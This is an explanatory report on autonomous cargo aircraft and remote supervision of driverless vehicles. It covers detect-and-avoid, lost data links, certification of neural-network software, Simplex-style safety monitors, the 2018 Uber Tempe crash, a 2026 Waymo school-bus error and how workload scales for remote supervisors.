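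According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), the remote pilot of its Caravan is the pilot in command, talks to air traffic controllers through the aircraft's radios and updates the flight plan. AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft* reports that Merlin, a Boston company, wants its software to help with communications too. Software that did this alone would have to turn hurried speech on a noisy channel into an altitude and a heading. Pilots repeat each instruction so that controllers can correct anything misheard, and a controller could catch some of a machine's errors in the same way.

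AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* reports that Joby's Caravan changed its route to avoid thunderstorms while crossing the United States. A person probably chose those detours, since the remote pilot updates the flight plan. Ice is harder to manage from a distance, because a pilot aboard can see it building up on the wing strut, while an aircraft with no one aboard needs a detector and a rule for when to turn back.

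If the only engine stops, the autopilot can hold the best gliding speed and turn towards a runway. A Caravan that glides ten metres forward for every metre down can travel about 30 kilometres from a height of three kilometres. There may be no runway that close in northern New Mexico, in which case a pilot would look for a flat field or an empty road. A terrain database can identify flat ground, but it can't show whether people are currently camping there.

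The autopilot also lands the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* reports that Joby's can use sensors and imagery to land at unfamiliar airfields. Something still has to check that the runway is clear. After shutdown, before ground staff walk up to the cargo door, they need to know that the propeller won't start again, and there is no pilot to signal that it is safe to approach.

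On this flight the autopilot does nearly all of the flying, while the remote pilot still makes most of the judgements. Sensors now have to detect what the pilot used to notice by being in the aircraft, and nobody has a complete list of those things.

### Detecting and avoiding other aircraft

Pilots have to look out for other aircraft even when a controller is watching on radar, and they aren't very good at it. According to guidance from America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot an aircraft, recognise that it is on a collision course, decide what to do and get their own aircraft to start manoeuvring.

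A detect-and-avoid system replaces this lookout. It picks up the position signals that most aircraft transmit. Many gliders, balloons and older aeroplanes transmit nothing, so the system also needs a radar or cameras. Reliable has built its own radar for its aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026). Software then combines the detections into tracks, throws out false ones such as lorries on a road, and projects each track forward. If one will pass too close, the software works out a turn or climb that avoids it without creating another conflict. It can suggest this manoeuvre to the remote pilot or fly it immediately.

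Suppose a Caravan flying at 170 knots meets a light aircraft coming straight at it at 120 knots, so that they close at 149 metres per second. One American standard sets a separation of roughly 1,200 metres between aircraft passing at the same height. Turning at 3 degrees per second, the Caravan needs about 25 seconds to move that far sideways. If it also needs 5 seconds to confirm the track and start the turn, its radar should detect the other aircraft at about 30 × 149 metres, or 4.5 kilometres. (This is a slight overestimate, because the closing speed falls as the Caravan turns.) If the software also waits 15 seconds for a remote pilot to reply, the distance rises to 6.7 kilometres. So the aircraft should be able to turn without waiting for the remote pilot's answer.

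Small, slow aircraft near the ground are the hardest to detect, because the radar also picks up hills and ground traffic. Fibreglass gliders reflect little radar energy. An approver should ask for the detection range for each type of aircraft the freighter could meet, and for the false alarm rate, since a needless turn near a busy airport can cause a conflict.

Controllers also rely on pilots to see other aircraft. At a busy airport, they might ask a pilot to follow "the Cessna ahead" and keep clear of it visually. A freighter with nobody aboard has to either decline the request or identify the right Cessna from its tracks of nearby aircraft, and controllers need to know which it will do.

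### When the radio link drops

The aircraft receives regular messages from the ground. If they stop for longer than a set time, it changes its transponder code (in the United States, to 7400) to show controllers that it has lost its link. It then follows a route that the remote pilot set before departure. It might circle for a while in case the link returns, then continue to its destination or land at another airport. Controllers need to know this plan beforehand so that they can keep other aircraft out of the way.

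In some systems, such as Joby's, the remote pilot talks to the air traffic controller through the aircraft's radios. If the link to the aircraft fails, the pilot also loses contact with the controller and has to telephone instead.

The chief designer of the NORINCO LUCA, a Chinese freighter that can drop pallets by parachute, says a lost data link "does not affect the mission" (Global Times' *China's 7-ton-class logistics drone completes airdrop test, advancing intelligent delivery capabilities*). Being able to continue without the link is useful when the aircraft is dropping tents into an earthquake zone. In shared airspace, completing the mission may be the wrong aim and matters less than doing what controllers expect, because a controller might have been about to turn the aircraft away from an airliner when the link failed.

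In a large fleet, lost links would be routine. One hundred aircraft each flying 20 hours a day fly a total of 730,000 hours a year. If each aircraft's link works 99.9 per cent of the time, the aircraft spend a combined 730 hours a year without one, or two hours a day. A second link that is just as reliable and fails independently would cut this to about 44 minutes a year. But two links aren't independent if both run through one control centre. On average, 83 aircraft are in the air at any moment, and a power cut at that centre could leave them all without a pilot. Even when the links work, it matters how many aircraft one person can supervise.

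### What the developers have flown

Joby has logged more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours using technology it acquired when it bought the company Xwing in 2024. During a military exercise around Hawaii in 2025, its Caravan flew more than 7,000 miles in over 40 hours, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025). The remote pilots were mostly in Guam, more than 3,000 miles away, and each flight had a safety pilot aboard.

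Reliable's 2023 flight had nobody aboard, but it was short and stayed near one airport. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* mentions a team of visual observers on the ground, so the flight was a weak test of detect-and-avoid. In October 2026 the company began flying at Albuquerque's main airport, where civil and military aircraft share the runways (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). AVweb notes that the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard the first demonstration.

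Merlin's software has flown hundreds of times on Caravans, King Airs and other aircraft, according to AVweb's *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept*. For larger aircraft, the company presents it as an aid to the crew. Merlin and the manufacturer Textron have shown a design for a military freighter with cargo space in place of the cockpit, but haven't announced when it will fly.

The Chinese programmes start with aircraft that have no crew on board. The LUCA, which can carry 3.5 tonnes, first flew in March 2026, and a ground station monitored it throughout its airdrop test. The W5000, which flew for half an hour in November, has a range of about 1,600 miles (Ryan, 2026, *China’s Largest Uncrewed Cargo Aircraft Completes First Flight*). The Huanying 60 will be much larger, with a maximum take-off weight of 61 tonnes. Chinese analysts say that certification rules for a civil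 uncrewed aircraft of that size still have to be worked out from scratch, according to Global Times' *World's first 20-ton-payload uncrewed cargo aircraft enters engineering phase*.

| Aircraft | Main flights | Anyone aboard? | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joby's Caravan | 800 automated hours, including Hawaii and a trip across the United States | Safety pilot on both of those | Remote pilot, up to thousands of miles away |
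| Reliable's Caravan | 12 minutes in 2023 | Nobody | Remote pilot 50 miles away, with observers on the ground |
| Reliable's Caravan | Albuquerque demonstrations in 2026 | Not disclosed for the first | Remote pilot |
| Merlin's test aircraft | Hundreds of flights | Pilots | Crew aboard |
| NORINCO LUCA | First flight and airdrop test in 2026 | Nobody | Ground station |
| W5000 | 30 minutes in 2026 | Nobody | Ground station |

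These flights show that automation can handle a normal trip, but they provide almost no evidence about how often it would crash. Even if Joby had no accidents in its 800 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the accident rate of about one per 270 hours, which would be terrible.

### Flying 20 hours a day

American rules allow a lone pilot at a small cargo carrier to fly 8 hours in 24 and 1,400 hours a year. An aircraft flying 20 hours a day logs 7,300 hours a year, enough to use up the annual allowance of five pilots. If the cockpit is empty, no pilot has to rest before the aircraft leaves again.

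The aircraft wears out faster. An inspection required every 100 flight hours is due every five days. The maker of the Caravan's engine recommends an overhaul after about 3,600 hours, which this aircraft reaches in six months. Much of the fatigue risk could move from pilots to mechanics, who would do far more work, often at night. They would also have fewer clues about faults, because no pilot would report a new vibration or a brake that pulls to one side. An uncrewed aircraft has to record these signs, and somebody has to act on the recordings.

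Flying 20 hours a day is also barely possible on short routes. If each flight takes an hour and a half, the aircraft makes about 13 flights a day and spends four hours on the ground, or 18 minutes between flights. The LUCA's developer quotes 15 minutes for unloading and loading, which leaves three minutes for everything else, including the inspection. Even long-haul airliners seldom average more than about 15 hours a day. An approver who sees 20 hours a day in a business plan should ask when the aircraft will be maintained.

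Short flights also mean more take-offs and landings, which is when many accidents happen. At 13 flights a day, the fleet of one hundred would land more than 470,000 times a year. A target for accidents per hour is the same for an hour of cruising as for an hour with two landings.

### How many accidents to expect

The fleet's 730,000 hours a year make it easy to see what different accident rates would mean.

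| Accidents per flying hour | Expected accidents | Time without an accident to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | 7.3 a year | 5 months |
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | One every 16 months | 4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | One every 1,370 years | 4,100 years |

The last column uses 95 per cent confidence.

Small commercial aircraft now have an accident rate close to the one in the first row. According to the NTSB, American on-demand operators have in recent years had roughly one accident per 100,000 hours, and perhaps a fifth of those were fatal. These figures are only a rough guide to cargo because they include passenger charters as well as small freighters. At that rate, the fleet would have about seven accidents a year. A small freighter flying 700 hours a year would have one every 143 years on average, while one flying 7,300 hours would have one every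 14 years, despite being equally safe per hour.

So a fleet could show fairly quickly that it is no worse than today's small operators, although it would have to be a good deal better than them to have much chance of going five months without an accident. It is harder to demonstrate the much lower probabilities that aviation demands of individual systems.

### Allowed failures depend on severity and aircraft class

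The worse the consequences of a system failure would be, the less often aviation regulators allow it. For smaller aircraft, long-standing FAA guidance also varies the limits by size and type. The figures below are the maximum allowed probabilities of each failure per flying hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Light single-piston aircraft | Caravan's class | Airliner | Airliner software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
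| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work, discomfort or minor injuries | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour is the limit for each possible catastrophic system failure, not for accidents as a whole. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators therefore allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate. If every one of those failures occurred at its limit, our fleet would lose an aircraft to a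 system failure about every 14 years.

These definitions assume that people are aboard. "More work for the crew" means something different when the crew is a thousand miles away, and the crash of an empty aircraft may kill nobody, so the developer has to reassess every failure.

Joby describes fitting its system to an already certified aircraft as an immediate path to autonomous cargo. There are decades of experience with the airframe and engine, but the original assessors could assume that a pilot would deal with many of the failures. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS, software that could push down the nose of the 737 MAX. It rated a fault in MCAS as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds. Two crews could not, and 346 people died in the crashes.

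### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

The NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli explained the difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing, a developer needs about three billion hours without a failure, which would take the fleet 4,100 years. Testing to the Caravan's limit of 10⁻⁸ would still take 410 years.

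They also considered ways around the problem. A developer could fix each fault that testing reveals, plot the failure rate as it falls, and project the curve down to 10⁻⁹. But the projection goes far beyond the data, and a fix can introduce a new fault.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. They had 27 programs written to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, because different programmers had trouble with the same cases. Butler and Finelli point out that showing the versions are independent enough would take as much testing as showing the combined failure rate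 directly.

Computers have changed part of this argument since 1993. Ten thousand processors, each simulating flight at a thousand times normal speed, could get through three billion hours in under two weeks, so the number of hours is no longer the obstacle. But the simulator would have to produce rare conditions as often as they occur in real flight, and an error in the simulated weather or sensors could easily change the estimated chance of failure by more than one in a billion.

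Regulators therefore examine how the developer built the software. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that the developer has to link the software's behaviour to written requirements and show through tests that it satisfies each one. At level A, the tests must also show that every condition in every decision can affect the outcome. For example, if the code lowers the landing gear when the aircraft is "low and slow", one pair of tests has to change only the height and another only the speed.

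None of this work produces an estimate of how often the software will fail. A regulator who accepts level A software believes that such careful work leaves few serious faults, and airliner software's good record supports that belief. The method requires that people can write down what the software should do and then trace that intention through the code.

### Why learned components fit badly

Nobody can write down all the ways another aircraft might look through a camera, so developers train a neural network on labelled pictures instead. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that much of the intended behaviour is then implicit in the training data, and that an engineer can't trace a requirement to particular numbers inside the network. They add that the usual tests of whether every part of the code has run become useless,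 because almost any picture uses every part of the network, so one test can score 100 per cent.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore says it will at first accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if the developer trains them on labelled examples before the flight and then freezes them. The FAA is deciding case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, the avionics company where Cofer works, on how to approve a small network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. This is a level D function because the pilot can ignore bad advice.

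The limit at level C fits Butler and Finelli's argument. A "major" failure is allowed to happen once in 100,000 hours, a rate that a developer can realistically test for. At levels A and B, regulators have to rely on the design process, which a neural network disrupts.

By late 2026 the rules were still unfinished:

- EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, as EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. In June 2026 it put out new draft guidance that, for the first time, explores systems whose human user is remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August (EASA (2026)). By September it was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.
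- The FAA had a 2024 roadmap and its agreements on individual projects. The roadmap recommends starting with less critical uses and with systems that don't keep learning in service.
- SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE were still drafting a joint standard, ARP6983 or ED-324. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition stops at level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors, both of which matter a great deal when a person commands an aircraft over a data link.

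PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that uses a neural network to spot other aircraft, illustrates the difference between assisting a pilot and replacing one. Daedalean expected to have level C approval for it by the end of 2025, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). AOPA describes PilotEye as a backup to existing traffic systems that alerts the pilot. If the system misses a glider, the pilot may still see it. In an aircraft with no one aboard, the camera might be the only thing that could detect the glider, so missing it could be catastrophic. The same network would therefore need a higher level of assurance than any of the new rules cover.

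### A simple monitor with a backup

One way round this is to let the complex software fly the aircraft while a much simpler program, the monitor, checks it. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this idea as the Simplex architecture. When the complex software proposes a manoeuvre, the monitor calculates, many times a second, whether a simple backup controller could still save the aircraft if the manoeuvre went ahead. The monitor switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible, and the backup might just level the wings and climb.

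Suppose a freighter must stay at least 150 metres above the ground and is descending at 10 metres per second. The backup takes 2 seconds to respond and can then slow the descent by 2 metres per second every second. The aircraft drops 20 metres before the backup responds and another 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres while it levels off, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at 195 metres or higher. At 5 metres per second the aircraft would lose only about 16 metres, and the monitor could switch as low as 167 metres.

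Whatever errors the complex software makes, the aircraft will now stay above 150 metres as long as the height reading, the monitor and the backup work. Engineers can check those few parts by traditional methods. The American F-16 fighter already has a similar system, which works without any information about the pilot's mental state and has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

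If the complex software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to deal with one such error in 100,000, the rate of unhandled dangerous errors is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. A blocked sensor that gives both programs the wrong height would make them fail together.

ARP4754, a widely used aviation standard for system design, lets a developer build one part to level A and an independent part to level C when both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. That could allow learned software under the present limit. But Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that EASA won't accept a lower level for a network simply because it is part of a larger system. The developer has to show that the monitor catches the network's errors.

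Monitors work best for limits that a simple program can measure, such as height, speed, fuel and distance from a boundary. They help much less when a network fails to detect a glider, because the monitor would have to detect the glider itself and would no longer be simple. Radar can check some of the camera's reports, but neither can check whether the software has interpreted a controller's instruction correctly. Those parts of the pilot's job should stay with a person for now, or the aircraft should avoid airspace where they matter.

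The aircraft also needs a safe action to switch to. Climbing is a good response to rising ground, but a poor one to ice or an aircraft directly above.

### Whether an empty aircraft can meet a lower standard

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's roadmap treats cargo operations, along with drones and experimental aircraft, as lower-risk places to try out AI. A good argument for this is that when a small freighter crash kills someone, it is usually the pilot. With pilots aboard, our fleet would have about 1.5 fatal accidents a year at today's rate. Removing the pilots would prevent most of those deaths even if the aircraft crashed just as often.

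How many people would still die depends heavily on the route. Suppose a crash sweeps across 1,000 square metres and kills 30 per cent of the people there. In a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, that is 0.3 deaths per crash, so seven crashes a year would kill about two people, which is slightly worse than the piloted fleet. Over ranch land with one person per square kilometre, the fleet would kill someone about once in 450 years. These numbers are invented, and real routes mix the two, because airports tend to be near towns and crashes tend to be near airports. But they show why permission for the desert between Albuquerque and Durango shouldn't extend automatically to Los Angeles. The danger also depends on the aircraft's size. The Huanying 60 will weigh about as much as a small airliner and would do as much damage on the ground.

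One advantage of an uncrewed aircraft is that if its engine stops, it can head for the emptiest ground within reach and be wrecked there. A pilot wants to survive the landing, and may choose a road with cars on it. An approver could require an uncrewed aircraft to choose the emptiest ground.

None of this helps the people in other aircraft. A collision with an airliner is just as dangerous to its passengers whether or not the freighter has a pilot aboard. Detect-and-avoid, the altimeter and the lost-link plan should therefore meet at least the standard that would apply with people aboard. A lower standard might be reasonable for systems whose failure could only bring the aircraft down on empty land, and systems that only keep a crew alive, such as cockpit oxygen, can be removed.

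People living under a flight path also face a risk that depends on how many aircraft pass over them. Unlike a pilot, they aren't paid to accept it, and most never agreed to it. If a freighter that used to fly 700 hours a year now flies 7,300 on the same routes, their risk rises about tenfold unless its crash rate per hour falls. To leave them no worse off, an operator that flies around the clock would have to cut its accident rate from one in 100,000 hours to about one in a million.

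## What remote helpers and supervisors can and cannot do

An operator that takes the pilot out of a cargo plane, or the driver out of a taxi, usually keeps some people on the ground to deal with whatever the machine can't. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, identified a problem with this kind of arrangement, using examples from industrial plants and flight decks. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. Those tend to be the hard tasks, and the people doing them no longer get practice on the easy ones.

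There are three main ways to keep a person involved, and they need different things from that person.

| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time to act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches constantly | What is around the vehicle and what the machine is about to do | A second or two on the road | Attention drifts |
| Takes over on request | Enough about the situation to control the vehicle, and how to control it | Seconds on the road, sometimes minutes in the air | Acts before understanding, or is out of practice |
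| Answers questions | What the question is for and what the machine will do with the answer | As long as the vehicle can safely wait | Gives a wrong answer, or a late one |

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge cites his work for her claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim is a little too strong, since Mackworth's watchers still caught most of the jumps. But a supervisor who misses a quarter of the dangers is poor protection if there is no other safeguard.

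An alarm can alert a supervisor to a fault, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make supervisors keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. An autopilot can hold an aircraft steady as ice builds up on the wings, and the supervisor may not notice a problem until the autopilot can no longer compensate.

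Companies often install a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, so a human supervisor can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. On the road, the supervisor may have only a second or two to respond when a result looks wrong.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

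The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her after that.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path |
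| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept losing the best evidence that she was crossing the road, her steady movement across it. It never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but its designers hadn't programmed it to allow for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

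The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms. The software was meant to check the hazard while the safety driver took over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

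The car had about 22 metres left when it detected the emergency. Braking close to its limit then would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 mph. Volvo's emergency braking system might have done better, but Uber had it switched off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, a car with the system on avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

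All this left the safety driver as the main protection. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds to one second before the impact. She began to steer two-hundredths of a second before the car hit Herzberg, and braked afterwards. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

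Mackworth's half hour does not fully explain this, because Vasquez's longest look down, of 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes into her 39 minutes on public roads, on the same stretch of road. She had chosen to do something else. Still, she had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and people monitor a system less well the more reliable it seems.

Uber made that worse by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017 and by seldom checking the recordings from the cameras pointed at its safety drivers. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

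Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, the backup driver in the car, was the only person to face criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

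When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and monitored their attention in real time. A company can do that for a few dozen test cars, but putting staff in every car would defeat the purpose of a driverless taxi service. Moving them to a distant office would add a delay, and the job would be just as dull.

### Taking over on request

If the machine watches the road and calls for a person only when it needs one, that person doesn't have to stay alert to an empty road, but must work out what is happening after the call comes. Bainbridge reports that operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on much less information.

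The person may also be out of practice. A plant operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect when taking over and make the process swing back and forth. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or the operator's own mistakes. The job also needs more skill than normal, because something has usually gone wrong by the time the person is called in. Bainbridge noticed that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand. The next generation would not have that experience, which is a problem for any control centre that plans to keep relying on former pilots.

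In a driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from the automation when there was no emergency. At 65 mph, a car travels about 750 metres in 26 seconds. In another simulator study, by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers who had resumed control needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. People respond faster in emergencies, but a driver can have a hand on the wheel without knowing what is going on.

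A remote driver also has to cope with delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office into seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It reports that one company's delays average 300 milliseconds from the car to the helper and 80 milliseconds from the helper to the car. That company doesn't allow remote driving, but if it did, a car at 65 mph would travel 11 metres between an event and the arrival of the remote driver's command, even if the driver reacted instantly. At 10 mph it would travel 1.7 metres.

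This is probably why companies allow so little remote driving. Aurora (2026) told the senator that nobody can drive its trucks remotely. Tesla replied that its helpers can take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained helper prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

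Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants applies well to vehicles. If stopping is simple and causes little disruption, the machine should stop by itself, as a taxi on a quiet street can. If a failure takes several minutes to develop, a person may have time to deal with it, provided they practise often on a good simulator. If it takes seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable, and if engineers can't make it so and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. A remote pilot might have time to help choose a landing place after an engine failure at 3,000 metres, but not to respond to an aircraft that suddenly appears ahead.

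### The wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistance avoids most of these problems, because the helper doesn't have to control the car and the car can usually wait. It can still fail. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a helper a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The helper wrongly answered "no", and the car drove on.

The bus was picking up children in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and another went by while the Waymo waited for an answer from the helper, who was more than 1,000 miles away in Novi, Michigan. There was no crash. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings, which don't explain the helper's mistake.

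Several explanations are possible. A strobing light can be dark in a single frame of video, or the picture may have been out of date. Cars streaming past the bus may have made it look as if it wasn't loading, or the helper may have been careless.

Whatever the reason, the car and the helper each had part of what a driver would have understood. The car had rightly stopped and had identified the deciding fact. The helper presumably knew why people stop for school buses. But the question was about the signals, and a person answering a stream of short questions may not consider that a "no" will send a car past a group of children. A driver who wasn't sure about the lights would have kept waiting because of the children, but here nobody was responsible for thinking about them once the helper had answered the question about the lights.

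The car could have treated the answer as evidence instead of as a decision. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the signals are active, and that helpers answer this question correctly 98 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 such scenes, the signals are active in 900, and helpers wrongly say "no" in 18 of them. In the other 100, they rightly say "no" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "no" answers are wrong, which means that after a "no" there is still about a 16 per cent chance that the bus is loading. That is far too high to drive on when waiting would take perhaps a minute. If a second helper independently says "no", the chance drops to about 0.4 per cent, though two people looking at the same bad picture may well make the same mistake. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones.

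All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and it does, but only for advice about what a scene means. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect. In a video Waymo mentions in its reply, a car delays taking a helper's suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. But a car that asks for help because it doesn't know what the scene means can't do much to check the answer, so the safeguard is weakest in the cases where companies most need helpers.

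### What the companies told the senator

Senator Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the seven companies in February 2026. His own office ran the inquiry, not a Senate committee, and took a critical view from the start. The inquiry is still the most detailed public account of how these companies use remote staff.

None of the companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that it would not be very informative anyway, because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before a helper answers. California's data has since provided the figure for that state.

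Waymo was the only company with helpers overseas. About half of its helpers work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules where its cars drive, retests them every six months, and keeps the most complex work, such as dealing with collisions and the police, for a team in the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that foreign licences are no substitute for American ones and that distance raises the typical one-way delay from 150 milliseconds within the United States to 250 from abroad.

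The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the exchange takes several seconds and the car is standing still. The licence may matter more, since someone who learned to drive in Manila may never have seen a bus with a stop arm. But the helper who got the Austin question wrong was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

Helpers' working conditions vary between companies. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, day or night. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, they get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's helpers actively work for about seven and a half hours, with two short breaks and lunch. These schedules aren't directly comparable with Mackworth's half hour, because helpers who answer questions have something to do. But 12 hours is a long time to keep giving careful answers.

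The inquiry didn't find out how often helpers are wrong, which is the figure that would be most useful to an approver. Waymo tracks whether helpers' answers are correct and how long they take, but it gave no error rate in its reply. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that Waymo's remote assistance programme follows the industry's recommended practice, which is reassuring about training but doesn't measure accuracy. If helpers made one serious mistake in every 1,000 interventions, they would have made about 160 in California from July to September, or nearly two a day.

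In March Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill setting standards for helpers' location, qualifications and communication delays (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The bill would also require companies to report more about their remote operations. Those reports should include error rates and waiting times.

### Twenty aircraft and one supervisor

How many vehicles one person can look after depends on how often each one needs help and for how long. Suppose a supervisor has 20 aircraft, and each needs three minutes of help every two hours. That makes 60 minutes of work in every 120, so the supervisor is busy half the time and could, in theory, take on many more aircraft.

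But calls arrive irregularly. If they come at random, half of them will arrive while the supervisor is dealing with another aircraft. The average wait is the length of a call multiplied by the share of time the supervisor is busy, divided by twice the share that is free. For 20 aircraft, that gives 3 × 0.5 ÷ (2 × 0.5), or a minute and a half.

| Aircraft | Share of time busy | Average wait for help |
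|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 28 | 70% | 3.5 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |

The three minutes must also include the time the supervisor takes to understand the problem. If checking the aircraft's position, the weather and the remaining fuel adds two minutes to each call, 20 aircraft keep the supervisor busy 83 per cent of the time, and the average wait rises from a minute and a half to more than 12 minutes.

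Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each aircraft runs into trouble independently. A line of thunderstorms could make five of the 20 call at once. The last would wait 12 minutes, during which a Caravan at 170 knots covers about 63 kilometres. If satellite navigation failed and all 20 called together, the last would wait 57 minutes, which is longer than the 45 minutes of reserve fuel that American rules require on an instrument flight.

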